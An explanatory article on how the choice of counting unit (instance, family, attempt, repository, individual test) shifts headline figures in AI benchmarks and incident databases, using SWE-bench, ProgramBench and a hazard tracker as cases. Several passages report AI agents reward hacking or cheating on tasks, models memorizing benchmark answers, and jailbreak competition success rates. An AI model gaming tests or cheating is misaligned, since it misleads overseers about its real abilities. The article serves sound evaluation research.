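# How the choice of counting unit changes headline numbers in AI benchmarks and incident databases

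## What a counting unit is and how it changes an average

A headline number is the single figure people usually quote from a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models), a database or an announcement. It might be the 78% of a test that a model solves, the several hundred incidents a database lists for the year, or the number of flaws a company finds in a web browser. Every headline number depends on a counting unit, which is whatever counts as one in a total or is weighted equally in an average. Most headlines leave out the unit, so it is easy to overlook. Changing it can double a total or reverse the order of two models, even though every underlying result stays the same.

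### What can count as one

In tests, the usual starting unit is the attempt, which is one run of a model on one instance. An instance is one test item, such as one software issue to fix. Instances often belong to families that share a source, a template or a skill, so their results tend to be correlated. An index that combines several benchmarks may give each benchmark equal weight. Counts can also use units smaller than an attempt. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and the monitor labels both the whole run and the individual actions in it. A run with forty forbidden actions adds one to a count of runs and forty to a count of actions.

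Harms can be counted as reports, events or campaigns. An incident report is one source document, such as a news article. Ten articles about one car crash make ten reports and one event, and fifty frauds by the same gang could count as fifty events or as one campaign. One tally of complaints about AI agents, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has a headline number of 3,607 incidents, with the warning that these are "Reports, not verified events". An automated classifier gives each report one or more categories, such as "destructive actions" or "sycophancy", and the category counts on the site add up to 4,902, which is 36% more than the headline number.

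A finding is one suspected software flaw logged by a person or a tool, whether or not anyone has checked it. Three tools may log the same bug as three findings, and some findings turn out not to be bugs. A confirmed bug may then get a CVE record, which is an entry with its own identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. One record can also be a rollup that covers many separately fixed bugs, as with the browser release Firefox 150.

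A rate also depends on the unit in its denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The difference is 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of the passes. Kouremetis leads with the 37.1% and contrasts it with two earlier audits. One, by the US standards institute NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and the other found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The 3.4% has the same denominator as the 37.1%, but NIST's 0.3% should be compared with the 15.4%. The gap is still very large in both comparisons, so the unit does not explain it. Different models and detection methods might, and NIST cautions that its benchmarks may have results from different sets of models or different numbers of attempts per task.

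### Per-instance and per-family averages

Suppose a test has $F$ families and $n$ instances in all. Family $f$ contains $n_f$ instances, and a model solves a share $s_f$ of them. The per-instance average, in which every instance weighs the same, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{f} n_f s_f$$

The per-family average is the mean of the families' own means, so that every family weighs the same:

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f} s_f$$

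Many papers call these the micro average and the macro average. An invented test with three families of 80, 10 and 10 tasks shows how much they can differ.

| | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| Family of 80 tasks | 72 (90%) | 56 (70%) |
| Family of 10 tasks | 3 (30%) | 7 (70%) |
| Family of 10 tasks | 3 (30%) | 7 (70%) |
| Per-instance average | 78% | 70% |
| Per-family average | 50% | 70% |

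Model A leads by 8 points when the large family has 80% of the weight in the average and trails by 20 when it has a third, although the underlying results are the same. Model A is 20 points better on that family and 40 points worse on the other two, so it leads whenever the large family has more than two thirds of the weight.

The per-instance average is the chance that the model solves a task picked at random from the whole test. It suits readers whose own work has the same mix of tasks as the test. The per-family average is the chance of success when one first picks a family at random and then a task within it. It suits readers who care about breadth and are equally interested in each family. Neither average is correct in general. Family sizes often reflect what was easy to collect, and the per-instance average then weights families by sizes that nobody chose deliberately. In SWE-bench,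 for example, a test of real software issues, one project (Django) supplies far more instances than any other. METR, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, compromises by using weights between those of the two averages.

The per-instance average minus the per-family average equals the covariance between family size and family score, divided by the mean family size. The covariance is positive when larger families tend to have higher scores. The difference is 28 points for Model A and zero for Model B, which scores 70% in every family. It is also zero for every model if all families have the same size. Even when the difference is not zero, the ranking stays the same if all models gain or lose about the same amount.

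Giving each family equal weight also has a drawback, because luck on a few tasks in small families can change the per-family average substantially. In the example, solving one more task in a family of ten raises the average by 3.3 points, while solving one more in the family of 80 raises it by 0.4.

### Several attempts at one instance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass an instance on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore often run several attempts per instance and combine the results into one score. The mean success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. Pass@k gives an instance full credit if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A stricter rule gives credit only if all $k$ succeed. If a model solves an instance with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its expected credit is $p$ under the mean success rate,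 $1-(1-p)^k$ under pass@k and $p^k$ under the stricter rule.

Suppose a test has ten instances and allows four attempts at each. Model C has a 50% chance of solving any instance on each attempt, while Model D always solves five instances and never solves the other five. Both have a mean success rate of 50%. Under pass@4, which requires only one of the four attempts to succeed, Model C scores 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. If all four must succeed, it scores 6%. Model D scores 50% under both rules. Pass@k suits settings where something can check the answers and keep a good one, or where an attacker needs to get through only once. The stricter rule better suits an agent that handles refunds unsupervised.

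Published results do not always make clear which of these units they use, or include enough information to convert between them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the model card for Anthropic's early model Claude 2. The card reports that 4 of 328 adversarial prompts, or 1.2%, drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 of them, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2% per response. Kaur objects that users receive responses, not prompts, so a claim about deployment needs the number of harmful responses.

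### What a 4% cheating rate can mean

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. It includes results from competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. These results give two very different success rates, depending on whether the unit is an attempt or a participant. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, counting each user message as one attempt, and 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once.

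The tracker also has a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Gray Swan defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, calculated as a "mean of 25 scenarios". This is a per-family average with the scenario as the family, so each scenario counts for 4% of the score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has 62.8%.

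Faisal's article describes Astra as having cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios", but the percentage refers to runs. With 25 scenarios, 0.8% would be a fifth of one scenario. The difference matters because a score near 4% could come from an agent that cheats on every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or from one that cheats in about one of every 25 runs of every scenario. A company could deal with the first agent by keeping it away from one kind of task, but that wouldn't work for the second. The ambiguity mostly disappears at the bottom of the table, because a mean of 62.8% over 25 scenarios requires the agent to have cheated in at least 16 of them.

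The concentrated pattern does occur. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall on a different cheating benchmark, which is still in development. Nearly all environments had a rate of about 0%, and only two had a substantial number of cheating runs. The author calls the work very tentative, and it does not show that Fable's 4.1% on Gray Swan's test is concentrated in the same way.

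Gray Swan publishes the full data per model and per environment, which is one level above the scenario, according to Faisal. That should be enough to separate the two extremes, since the cheating would appear either in one environment or in most of them, but an environment's rate can still average over several scenarios. Averaging over environments would also change the headline number. One scenario with constant cheating would produce 9.1% if it were the only scenario in its environment, and 1.8% if it shared the environment with four scenarios with no cheating.

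### Why related instances hold less information

Families matter because of weighting, and also because a hundred related results estimate a score less precisely than a hundred independent ones. A model that misunderstands a text will probably get several questions about it wrong, so a fifth wrong answer adds little information to the first four.

The usual measure of precision is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an endless supply of similar questions would give. The textbook formula assumes independent questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for questions that come in groups:

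$$SE_{clustered}^2 = SE_{naive}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs } a,b} d_a d_b$$

Here $d_a$ is the score on question $a$ minus the overall mean. The added term multiplies these differences for each pair of different questions within a group, counting each pair once, and adds up the products. If a model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If results within groups are unrelated, the products cancel and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

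Miller computed both versions of the error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions on each reading passage, and MGSM has the same school mathematics problems in ten languages. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would provide as much information as the full test. It equals the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

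| Test | Questions | Groups | Naive error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H and roughly a third of the information.

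For planning a test there is a shortcut, the design effect, which Kaur applies to AI safety benchmarks. In groups of $m$ instances, with correlation $\rho$ between any two results in the same group, each result varies together with itself and, to the extent $\rho$, with $m-1$ others. The variance of the mean therefore grows by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

and the effective sample size is the nominal number of instances divided by that factor. With 500 instances in groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and 500 / 3.4 is about 147. At a score of 70%, the 95% margin of error goes from about 4 points to more than 7. If the correlation were perfect, the 500 instances would be worth 20, one for each group. More instances from the same 20 groups help very little: doubling every group to 50 raises the effective sample size from 147 to 169, while adding 20 new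 groups of 25 raises it to 294.

Repeated attempts at one instance are also a group of related results. Chandrahas (2026) warns that treating them as independent understates the error, and *evalci*, a software library for comparing test results, resamples whole groups instead. More attempts per question reduce the error, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from questions the model never gets right to ones it always does. Two attempts per question cut the variance of the score by a third compared with one attempt, and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Kaur extends the point to human attackers. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred would make the evidence look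 far stronger than it is.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticize these corrections for relying on the central limit theorem, which justifies such error bars for large samples. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with a known true score and checked how often the stated intervals contained it. Even with 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When the questions came in groups, the clustered formula also fell short on small tests. Only a Bayesian method with an explicit model of the groups held up at every size. They consider the standard approach unreliable below "a few hundred datapoints" but decline to name a sharp threshold. Their objection is about the number of questions, but the same doubt applies to a long test with few groups, because the clustered formula estimates the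 spread between groups from those groups alone.

Gray Swan's 25 scenarios are few by this standard. If one scenario accounted for all of a 4% cheating rate, the standard error across scenarios would also be 4 percentage points. Redrawing 25 scenarios at random from the same set, with repeats allowed, would miss that scenario more than a third of the time and give a rate of zero. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If Gray Swan's interval accounts for differences between scenarios, a lower end above zero suggests that the model's cheating is spread over several scenarios. If the interval treats all runs as independent, it doesn't indicate whether the cheating is spread out or concentrated in one scenario.

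Grouping instances into families has two separate effects. Weighting changes the score, while clustering widens the uncertainty around it without changing the score itself. In the test with 500 instances in equal groups of 25, the per-instance and per-family averages are identical, but the margin of error nearly doubles. The invented test with three families shows both effects. Model B leads by 20 points on the per-family average, but A leads by 20 points in one family and B leads by 40 in each of the other two. If the three families are a sample of the many skills that could have been tested, the standard error of B's lead is also 20 points, so the lead could easily be luck. If those three skills are the only ones of interest, the spread between them adds no error, and the only uncertainty is about the tasks within each family.

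### A case where the unit barely matters

Unequal families do not always change a ranking. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. One category has 30 tasks, another has 22, and two have only one each. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance level. Ledneva and colleagues prefer the average over categories, but also computed the plain average over tasks as a check.

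The two rankings have a correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean an identical order. The typical model's score changes by 0.009, and the top five models are the same, though two of them swap places. No category here has a share close to the large family's 80% in the invented example, and most models' strong and weak categories roughly balance out under either set of weights. Counting first places gives a less clear result, since the model with the most wins is best on only 20 of the 100 tasks and 15 other models share the rest.

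The model Evo-1-131K shifts the most. Its score drops by 0.044 when categories, rather than tasks, get equal weight. It was trained only on the genomes of prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea), and its results vary widely between categories, so its score depends more than most on how much each category counts.

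## SWE-bench: counting issues or counting repositories

SWE-bench measures how well AI systems fix real problems in existing software. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 projects, including 231 from the web framework Django. The headline score weights every problem equally, so Django determines almost half of it. Weighting every project equally instead reverses the order of two leading systems, but it also makes the score much less precise.

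### How a bug fix becomes one instance

On the code-hosting site GitHub, people report bugs and request features in tickets called issues. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the project's code (its repository). For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 accepted pull requests that resolved at least one issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the tests with and without each fix, and dropped any pull request that caused errors or didn't turn at least one failing test into a passing one. That left 2,294 instances.

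The AI system receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes its own changes. An instance is resolved if every relevant test then passes. The headline number, "% resolved", is the share of instances resolved, so each instance has equal weight.

Strictly speaking, SWE-bench counts pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues join the texts of all issues that a pull request resolves, so three issues can make one instance. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses a case from SymPy, a mathematics library, where this went wrong. The pull request fixed three issues with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only the last. Models often fix the problem described and fail the tests for the other two. Counting by issue would give them one success out of three, while SWE-bench records a failure.

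"% resolved" also doesn't show the number of attempts. In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran a Fujitsu coding agent eight times on each instance of Verified. The average run resolved 67.7% of instances. The agent then used tests it had written to choose one of its eight solutions to each instance, which raised the published score to 74.8%. At least one of the eight runs succeeded on 81.6% of instances, and all eight succeeded on 46.8%.

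### Twelve repositories of very different sizes

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original instances, and OpenAI kept 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. Django's share rose from 37% (850 of 2,294) to 46%, because it kept a higher proportion of its instances than any other repository did. Flask went from eleven instances to one.

The table shows each repository's size and the Kozuchi Agent's results. The last column shows how much one more success in Verified raises the per-repository average, which is the per-family average with each repository treated as a family. One more success always raises the per-instance average by 0.2 points.

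| Repository | Full SWE-bench | Verified | Kozuchi Agent resolves | One instance adds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 850 | 231 | 177 (77%) | 0.04 |
| SymPy | 386 | 75 | 57 (76%) | 0.11 |
| Sphinx | 187 | 44 | 30 (68%) | 0.19 |
| Matplotlib | 184 | 34 | 23 (68%) | 0.25 |
| scikit-learn | 229 | 32 | 27 (84%) | 0.26 |
| Astropy | 95 | 22 | 13 (59%) | 0.38 |
| xarray | 110 | 22 | 18 (82%) | 0.38 |
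| pytest | 119 | 19 | 16 (84%) | 0.44 |
| Pylint | 57 | 10 | 3 (30%) | 0.83 |
| Requests | 44 | 8 | 8 (100%) | 1.04 |
| seaborn | 22 | 2 | 1 (50%) | 4.17 |
| Flask | 11 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 8.33 |

The agent's per-repository average is 73.2%, only 1.6 points below its headline number. Weighting each repository equally shifts 45% of the total weight between repositories, mostly away from Django, but the agent's poor results on Pylint and seaborn largely offset its perfect results on Requests and Flask.

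That small difference depends on very few instances. If the agent had failed the one Flask instance, its per-instance average would have dropped from 74.8% to 74.6%, and its per-repository average from 73.2% to 64.8%. When repositories are weighted equally, that instance counts as much as all 231 from Django. With its other results unchanged, the agent's per-repository average could range from 60.7% to 77.3% depending on the three instances from Flask and seaborn.

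The loss of precision can be calculated from the repository sizes. If a system has a 78% chance of resolving each instance, independently of the others, the 95% margin of error is about 3.6 points for the per-instance average and 9.5 points for the per-repository average. The per-repository average is then only as precise as a plain average over 73 instances, and three quarters of its variance comes from Flask and seaborn. Equal weights suit the full SWE-bench better because its smallest repository has eleven instances. Its per-repository average is as precise as a plain average over 644 instances.

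A compromise is to merge the smallest repositories. If Requests, seaborn and Flask are treated as a single family of 11 instances, no instance adds more than one percentage point to the score, and the Kozuchi Agent scores 71.9%. This is lower than either of the other averages because the agent's two perfect results no longer count as two of twelve families.

### Does the order of the leaders change?

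Individual results on Verified are public, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* has 67,000 of them, from 134 systems on 500 instances. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) recomputed the scores of 134 submissions, giving each repository equal weight. Two submissions tied for first on the ordinary score, at 79.2%. The table compares one of them with the submission that ranks first under equal weights.

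| Submission | Per-instance average | Per-repository average | 95% interval for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 76.8% | 69.0% to 83.3% |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.0% | 69.4% to 84.6% |

The order reverses, but neither order is well supported. The first lead is two instances out of 500. The second is 1.2 points, less than a third of what one seaborn instance contributes, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. The intervals may even be too narrow, because a method that estimates uncertainty by redrawing instances within each repository draws the same Flask instance every time and treats that result as certain.

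Huang also compared all 45 pairs among the top ten. Equal weights changed the gap by at least 2 points in 31 pairs, and by at least 5 points in 7 of those. Huang accepts a winner only if the gap is at least 2 points and the interval for the difference excludes zero. Under equal weights, 39 pairs failed that standard. After a correction for the 45 comparisons, the interval included zero for every pair. So the unit changes the estimated order, but the test has too few instances to show which of the leaders is better under equal weights.

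The largest change in any submission's score across the leaderboard was 12 points. Jimenez and colleagues found in 2023 that models tended to do well and badly on the same repositories, which usually keeps a ranking stable. But the gaps at the top are now so small that a slight difference in systems' strengths can reverse their order.

These comparisons are also partly between agents, because each submission combines a model with an agent, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard by September 2025, from only 59 distinct approaches. Many entries are the same agent with a different model, so an entry ranked 12th could rank higher if each approach were counted once. To compare models alone, the SWE-bench team runs each one in the same minimal agent.

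### Two audits of the same repositories

The choice of average also affects audits of the benchmark, though not always by much. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged 117 of the 500 instances (23.4%) for overspecified tests, which require details that the task description doesn't mention. The rates range from none of the eight Requests instances to half of the Pylint instances, but averaging the repositories' rates gives 24.4%.

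*SWE-ABS* (2026) examined the opposite problem, tests that let wrong solutions pass, and strengthened the tests of 251 instances, or 50.2%. Averaging the percentages for each repository gives 62.0%, mostly because of Flask and seaborn. They have three instances between them, and all three received stronger tests. Without those two repositories, the average would be 54.4%.

Weighting repositories equally can also make flawed instances count for more. Pylint supplies 2% of the instances in Verified but would have 8.3% of the weight, about four times as much. OpenAI describes a Pylint instance whose tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue description, so a valid solution that uses another name fails. Part of the low score on Pylint may therefore reflect bad tests.

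### Related issues within a repository

Instances from the same repository can be very similar. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, points out that two Django issues a week apart have very similar code and need almost the same supporting software. The 850 Django instances in the full benchmark run on 12 software environments. A model that has learned how Django is organized has an advantage on all 850 instances. Brand and Denain (2025) argue in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that models have probably been trained on these popular repositories, which could make the test easier than one that uses unfamiliar code of similar complexity.

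Instances in smaller subsets can be even more closely related. *SWE-Replay* (2026) lists the contents of Verified mini, a 50-instance version of Verified for cheaper testing. Half the instances come from Django, and 24 of those 25 have pull request numbers between 11,790 and 12,774. Django's numbers in the full benchmark run from about 5,000 to 17,000, so nearly all of the subset's Django instances come from one short stretch of the project's history. Its creators chose the instances to match Verified's difficulty and pass rates, which doesn't ensure the same variety of code.

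Two tasks can involve similar code without being duplicates, and the evidence for overlap is indirect. One way to estimate its effect is to measure how much results vary between repositories. Bahrami and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 70.8% to 78.4% for their agent's score when they treated all 500 instances as independent. When they resampled whole repositories instead, the interval widened to 67.0% to 79.8%. By that measure, the 500 instances give about as much precision as 175 independent ones.

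A correlation of only about 0.014 between results in the same repository would be enough to cause such a loss, because the average instance in Verified belongs to a repository with 129 instances. The estimate is rough because it rests on twelve groups of very unequal size. More than a third of the random redraws leave out Django, and others include it two or three times. The wider interval is appropriate only for claims about other repositories like these, not about these twelve.

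### When instances drop out

Not every published score covers all 500 instances. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484, because 16 do not run reliably on its computers. Some of their tests need internet access, for example, and others depend on incompatible software versions. OpenAI used 477 instances for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but later fixed the problems and went back to 500.

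If a tester drops $k$ of $n$ instances, the score changes by

$$s_{kept} - s_{all} = \frac{k}{n}\,(s_{kept} - s_{dropped})$$

where $s_{kept}$, $s_{dropped}$ and $s_{all}$ are the scores on the remaining instances, on the dropped ones and on the full test. With 16 of 500 missing, the factor is 3.2%. Epoch AI gives the extreme case: a model that resolves all the others and none of these 16 would gain 3.2 points. The real effect should be far smaller, since earlier runs by various models resolved 11 of the 16 at least once. For GPT-5 Mini, leaving them out changes the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. With 477 instances, the theoretical maximum is 4.6 points.

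For a very strong model, dropping instances can raise the score far more than it can lower it. A model that resolves 480 of 500 scores 96.0%. Dropping the 16 instances raises its score to 99.2% if it failed all of them, but lowers it only to 95.9% if it resolved all of them. Two laboratories that exclude different instances could therefore report different scores for equally good models.

The score also depends on how instances with missing results are counted. Bahrami and colleagues had no saved results for five instances and counted them as failures. Leaving them out would have raised the agent's score from 74.8% to 75.6%, the same gain as resolving four more instances.

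### What one point means in late 2026

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, according to OpenAI. DataNorth's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* reports a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released that July. That leaves about 20 instances unresolved. Gaining one more percentage point would mean resolving five of them, a quarter of the remaining failures, compared with a fiftieth for a model at 50%.

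Even so, a lead of five instances is weak evidence that one model is better. The evidence is strongest when the higher-scoring model resolves everything the other does, plus five more. But if the two models were equally good and each of those five instances was a coin toss between them, one of them would lead on all five one time in 16. The evidence is weaker if each model also resolved some instances that the other did not.

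The remaining instances may also be poor measures of skill. OpenAI audited 138 instances that its earlier model o3 did not consistently resolve, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 instances. These make up 16.4% of the full test, so a model must resolve some of them to score above 83.6%, and at least 62 to score 96%. OpenAI had described these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of Verified was flawed. If 10% were flawed, a model scoring 96% would have resolved at least 30 flawed instances.

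A model can pass such a test by guessing the missing detail or by having memorized it. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the description for some instances. In one Django task, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a memorized parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention. Models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed. A one-point lead, which amounts to five extra instances, could therefore come from more memorization. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on Verified and advises other developers to do the same.

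### Newer tests with more even repositories

Several newer benchmarks spread their tasks more evenly across repositories. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages, an average of about seven per repository. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) introduced SWEE-Bench, which goes further by taking at most nine tasks from any repository.

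Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The largest repository, the automation tool Ansible, supplies 96 of them, or 13%. The eight largest have 57 to 96 tasks each and 611 altogether. Because these repositories are similar in size, the choice of average matters much less. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged between 21% and 46% of the tasks in each of the eight, and the overall rate is 35.8% whether averaged over tasks or repositories.

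Spreading tasks more evenly across repositories doesn't guarantee better tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use it. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 59.4% for Verified, which is a share of only the 138 difficult instances that OpenAI audited. As a share of the whole test, the audits found flaws in at least 16.4% of Verified and in 27.4% to 34.1% of Pro, depending on whether the automated or the human review is used.

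Model rankings on these newer tests sometimes match those on Verified and sometimes do not. C# Corner's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5, Its Most Capable Model Yet* reported that the model, released in November 2025, had the best score on Verified and led in seven of eight languages on SWE-bench Multilingual. The Kozuchi Agent ranked in roughly the top tenth on both Verified (12th of 135) and a separate Java test (fourth of 42), although it scored 74.8% on Verified and only 32.0% on the Java test.

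Opus 4.5 did less well in Go on *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which uses 60 tasks each for Go and Python. With one attempt per task, it came third with 15.0%, behind GLM-4.7 with 17.2% and MiniMax-M2.1 with 15.6%. When a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, it came first with 25.0%, ahead of the other two with 23.3% each. The 95% intervals for a single attempt are more than 14 points wide, so neither order is reliable.

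Different repository weights cannot explain most of these changes, because the newer tests also include other languages and often harder tasks. On *SWE-rebench V2*, MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 15.6% of the Go tasks but 7.8% of those in Python, the only language in Verified. SWE-bench Pro was also harder at first, but the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Isolating the effect of the counting unit requires reweighting the same results, as Huang did.

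## Coding and hacking tasks: scoring the whole or the parts

Weighting repositories differently changes how much each SWE-bench instance counts, but each instance is still scored as a single pass or fail. Task splitting divides a task into many tests or steps, each worth some credit.

Suppose two models each try to rebuild ten programs, and each program has 100 tests. Model E passes 95 tests on every program. Model F passes every test on nine programs and none on the tenth.

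| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 95% | 90% |
| Programs with every test passed | 0% | 90% |
| Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | 100% | 90% |

Model E leads by 5 points when the unit is the test but trails by 90 when it is the completed program. The last row also counts whole programs, but with a slightly lower passing threshold, which raises Model E's score from 0% to 100%. When programs have equal weight, the share of programs completed can never exceed the average share of tests passed, because an incomplete program counts as zero in the first figure but usually earns partial credit in the second.

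### ProgramBench: no finished programs at launch

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in May 2026, came close to this situation. It tested nine models on rebuilding 200 existing programs from scratch. The agent receives the documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access and can write its version in any programming language. The originals range from a 212-line tool to large systems such as the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite.

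Hidden tests then check whether the new program behaves like the original, for example by printing the same output for the same input. Another AI agent wrote these tests by trying out the original program. The 248,853 tests range from 224 to 14,645 per program, with a median of 770.

The headline number, "% Resolved", is the share of programs that pass every test without a finding of cheating. Yang and colleagues also report the share of programs that pass at least 95% of their tests, and the percentage of tests each program passes.

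All nine models scored 0% on the headline measure. On the 95% measure, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.0% (six programs), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.5% (five) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.6%. The other six models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored 0%. Sonnet's 1.6% doesn't match any whole number of programs out of 200, so its denominator is probably smaller.

The number of successful runs depends heavily on the pass threshold. Of the nine models' 1,800 runs, none passed every test and about 14 passed at least 95%, but 207 passed at least 75%. Those 207 runs cover 88 different programs, so for almost half of the programs in the benchmark, at least one model built something that mostly behaved like the original.

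All nine models therefore tied on completed programs. The 95% measure separated three models, though the top two differed by only one program. The percentage of tests passed differed significantly between models, including those that scored zero on both other measures.

The tie lasted about a week, John Yang says in Snorkel AI's interview *Benchtalks #2* (2026). OpenAI's GPT 5.5 then became the first model to complete a program, a terminal animation called cmatrix that was one of the easiest tasks. Completing one program out of 200 gave it a score of 0.5%, which put it in first place. At launch, none of the three OpenAI models in the test had reached 95% on any program. Yang guessed that a model would complete 80% of the programs in a year to a year and a half.

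Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes two versions of ProgramBench, one that tests work with long inputs and one in which several agents work together. The second version counts a team as one entrant, so its score isn't directly comparable with a single agent's. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* page, which covers 12 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

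### What the test percentages add

Partial credit can show differences even when nearly every whole-task score is zero. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues required the models to write each program in a different language from the original. The scores of the two Opus models fell, while all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. If only completed programs had counted, the experiment would have shown no difference. The test percentages also show which programs are hard. Small command-line tools get higher scores than FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter, and the order of difficulty is broadly the same for every model.

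Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests a program passes doesn't reliably match the share of its features that work, and that one failed test can come from a fundamental flaw. They recommend using the percentages only to compare models with each other.

Easy tests can also inflate partial credit. To measure this, Yang and colleagues ran the tests on a dummy program that makes no real attempt at the task. It passed 18.5% of the tests written without quality checks and 3.7% of those written with them. They then removed the tests that the dummy could still pass. Removing such tests can considerably lower the percentage of tests a weak solution passes, but not a headline score that is already zero.

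Combining the percentages into one score also requires a weighting rule. If all 248,853 tests were pooled, the program with 14,645 tests would have 5.9% of the weight and the one with 224 would have 0.09%. Yang and colleagues calculate a separate percentage for each program, and averaging those would give each program 0.5% of the weight.

Tests on the same program are also closely related, since one wrong output format can fail hundreds of them. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between results on the same program, and ignoring differences in size, the effective sample size would be only about 2,000.

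### When every test must pass

If a model passes each of a program's $k$ tests independently with probability $p$, its chance of passing all of them is $p^k$, the same formula as for succeeding on all of $k$ attempts. With $p$ = 99%, the chance is about 11% for the program with 224 tests, but only about 1 in 2,300 for one with 770. For a 50% chance of passing all 770, $p$ would have to be 99.91%. Real tests tend to pass and fail together, which makes a perfect result more likely than the formula gives. Still, the strict score depends partly on how many tests the benchmark's creators wrote. Adding tests can only lower it or leave it unchanged, whereas the percentage of tests passed can rise or fall.

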